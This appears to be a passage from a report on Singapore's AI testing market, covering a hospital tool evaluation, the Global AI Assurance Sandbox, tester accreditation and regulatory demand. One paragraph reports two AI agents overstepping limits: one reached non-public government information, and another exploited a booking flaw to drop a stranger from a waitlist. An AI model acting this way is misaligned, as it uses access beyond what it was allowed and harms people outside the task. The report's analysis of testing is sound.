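SoftServe, a software consulting firm, tested the two steps separately. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised old reports, for which medical experts had prepared the right answers. SoftServe compared eight extracted facts and the final recommendation with those answers. It also wrote the guidelines as computer code to check whether each recommendation followed from the extracted facts. Simple consistency checks caught impossible combinations, such as a report with no adenomas (a type of polyp) that gave a size for the largest one. Most of these tests did not need a language model to judge the results.

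The scores are confidential, but the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes some of the findings. The tool sometimes got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation. For example, if a patient qualifies for an early return because of both the number and the size of their polyps, the tool can misread the size and still give the right advice. A test of the recommendation alone would miss this error, and the tool might then give bad advice to a patient who has only one large polyp. SoftServe also found that its own code had left out a few unusual cases.

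The case study concludes that extracting facts one at a time was much more accurate than extracting them all at once, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. SoftServe apparently used the one-at-a-time method to put the experts' answers into a standard format, then judged the hospital's tool against those answers. This would have given the one-at-a-time method an advantage.

The work took about 30 hours, which is short for a medical tool, and used a sample of only 100 reports. If the tool had been right on 95 of them, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points either way. With the 1,000 examples that the case study suggests for measuring accuracy in real use, the margin would fall to about 1.4 points, but somebody would have to label the other 900, and the hospital's experts were already short of time. The foundation published the case study even though it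 calls an expert's continued involvement "imperative" and the hospital had hoped to avoid manual checks.

### From the pilot to the Sandbox

In July 2025 IMDA and the foundation made the pilot permanent as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. They extended it to AI agents and opened it to sector regulators, according to MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025). The foundation introduces a company to suitable testers. The company and its tester negotiate their own terms and have three months to run the tests and write a case study for publication. The Sandbox gives no regulatory approval, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), so a bank that takes part still has to satisfy its regulator.

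By May 2026 the scheme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The pilot covered 17 of these in about three months, while the Sandbox appears to have added only the latest group of 13 in the following year. The comparison is a little harsh, because the pilot was a recruitment drive, while the Sandbox takes companies when they are ready and accepts only applications that teach the organisers something new. Still, the figures show no sign of rapidly growing demand.

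The new group included tools for hiring, legal research and accounting, and a chatbot that offers emotional support to children and young people. Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the Malaysian firm Fourtitude came back after taking part in the pilot. Their return is the best evidence that customers found the tests useful. None of the three had the same tester as in the pilot, so testers may find it hard to keep customers.

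### Accrediting the testers

Companies that have never bought an AI test have little idea how to judge a tester. In May 2026 Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the foundation runs. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the foundation argued that nobody had clearly defined what makes a testing firm qualified and that there were too few technical testers.

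The foundation assesses a firm's technical skill, finances, track record and capacity, and checks its technical claims against guidelines such as the starter kit. It charges no fee, and accreditation lasts 12 months. The firm must also commit to doing business in Singapore, which has little to do with competence but fits the aim of building an AI testing industry there.

IMDA announced the first five firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had worked with the foundation before, and between them they took part in 18 of the 30 tests, nine of the 17 in the pilot and nine of the 13 that followed. Advai, Asenion and Ernst & Young had also expressed interest in May but were not among the first five. They may not have applied, or may still be waiting, so their absence is weak evidence of how strict the assessment is.

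Accreditation covers only what a firm has shown it can do. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said it does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* also states that an assessment does not cover later changes to a system or the risks of connecting it to other companies' systems. These are large exclusions, since developers often replace the model inside an application, and a test of the old version may give a customer little information about the new one.

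Ng's examples show why the exclusion of other companies' systems matters. He described an agent that gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system, and another that, while booking a gym class, used a flaw in the booking system to remove someone else from the waiting list. Both agents did harm in other people's systems. A tester can check whether an agent respects limits on an imitation booking system, as the new kit recommends, but can't test it on every real system it might meet.

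Accreditation also leaves the tester's main conflict of interest in place. The company that wants a good result chooses and pays the tester, and a tester known for harsh reports may lose business. Financial auditors have the same problem, which is why courts and professional bodies can punish them for negligence. Singapore's scheme relies mainly on yearly renewal. The foundation has a conflict too, because it wants the market to grow and also decides who can enter it. It charges no fees, so it at least doesn't earn more by accrediting more firms.

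The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* starts instead with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an account of the information testers need, with professional certification or registration as a possible later step. This may give buyers better reasons to trust testers, though Singapore's approach gives them a list of testers sooner.

### Who has a reason to pay

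Testing remains largely voluntary. IMDA describes its starter kit as voluntary guidelines, and companies choose whether to join the Sandbox. Their reasons to pay for testing therefore have to come from existing laws, customers or fear of an embarrassing failure.

Existing laws probably matter most to demand for AI testing. The rules on a bank's investment advice apply whether a person or a program drafts the email, and recruitment laws in many places forbid unfair bias however an employer screens candidates. Nine of the pilot's cases involved rules of this kind. A bank or hospital can therefore justify the cost of a test without any law on AI, while an online shop with a chatbot has much less reason to buy one.

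The cost of testing seems modest for a large company. At an assumed S$200 an hour, 50 to 100 hours of work would cost S$10,000 to S$20,000. But the company also has to find data and free up its experts. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" for those without technical staff or large budgets. The foundation publishes no prices for the Sandbox. Testers may have charged less than usual, or nothing, in return for publicity and introductions, so the 30 tests don't show what customers would normally pay.

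The pilot's tests also differed from those in the hospital example at the start of this section. Most of the applications served staff, and only the company and its tester saw the results. The testers were mainly helping companies find faults in their own products, a useful service that companies may well pay for. But outsiders who want to know whether an application is safe get only a case study without scores, which does little to help buyers tell which products were made carefully.

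### The aviation comparison

Laws could create demand directly by requiring tests. On 17 September 2026 Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where passengers expect to land safely because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations". She argued that civil aviation would never have grown without such assurances, and that AI would need "similar set-ups" in time. According to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026), she also said that the safeguards were still being developed and needed more time for research and testing.

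An airline can't legally fly an aircraft without a certificate, so inspectors always have customers. A similar rule for AI would immediately create demand for testers, but it would work well only if the tests were reliable, and they aren't yet. Singapore and South Korea both ran one set of office tasks, and if the law had set a pass mark of 50%, one agent would have passed in Singapore's setup and failed in Korea's. Pilot participants asked for standards that would make two testers reach the same result on the same system. Until such standards exist, Teo has good reason to wait before making testing mandatory.

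The measures that followed on 14 October were voluntary or advisory and did not require companies to test anything. Along with the agent kit and the accredited firms, IMDA announced a taskforce of more than 20 experts on AI-enabled cyber threats, which is due to publish guidelines by mid-2027.

Singapore has gone further abroad. In September it joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration calling for binding international oversight of frontier models, and its foreign minister proposed a United Nations convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. The UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, called in October for minimum testing standards and certified auditors, and cited Singapore's safety institute as an example to follow. Such rules would apply first to the few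 companies that train frontier models. Singapore's accredited firms mostly test applications built on those models, so binding oversight might bring them little work.

### Firms, revenue and jobs

IMDA and the foundation give no revenue or job figures for AI testing in their descriptions of the pilot, the Sandbox or the accreditation scheme. The closest thing to a count of firms is the 16 testers in the pilot, several of them foreign, and the five accredited in October. PwC's total size would be a poor measure of the market, since AI testing is a small part of its work.

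Private investment may be a better sign. ST Engineering, a Singaporean defence and engineering group, plans to open a centre in 2027 to check the software in robots, drones and driverless taxis for hidden weaknesses, even without the source code. AIDX had also tested one of the company's own products through the Sandbox. One centre is a small sample, but ST Engineering evidently expects customers for this kind of work.

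No company or commercial product is documented as coming from a DTC grant. The announcements of the five accredited testers mention no such link, and the DTC's list of funded projects names no products. Two projects from the 2024 innovation call, one on evaluating AI with several parties and one on safeguarding large models, could plausibly lead to a testing product. For now, the DTC's clearest contribution to the market is the safety institute's work on the agent kit, which testers can use for free. NTU, the DTC's host university, has also been a customer, as its medical school had Knovel Engineering test a voice program that trains students to question patients.
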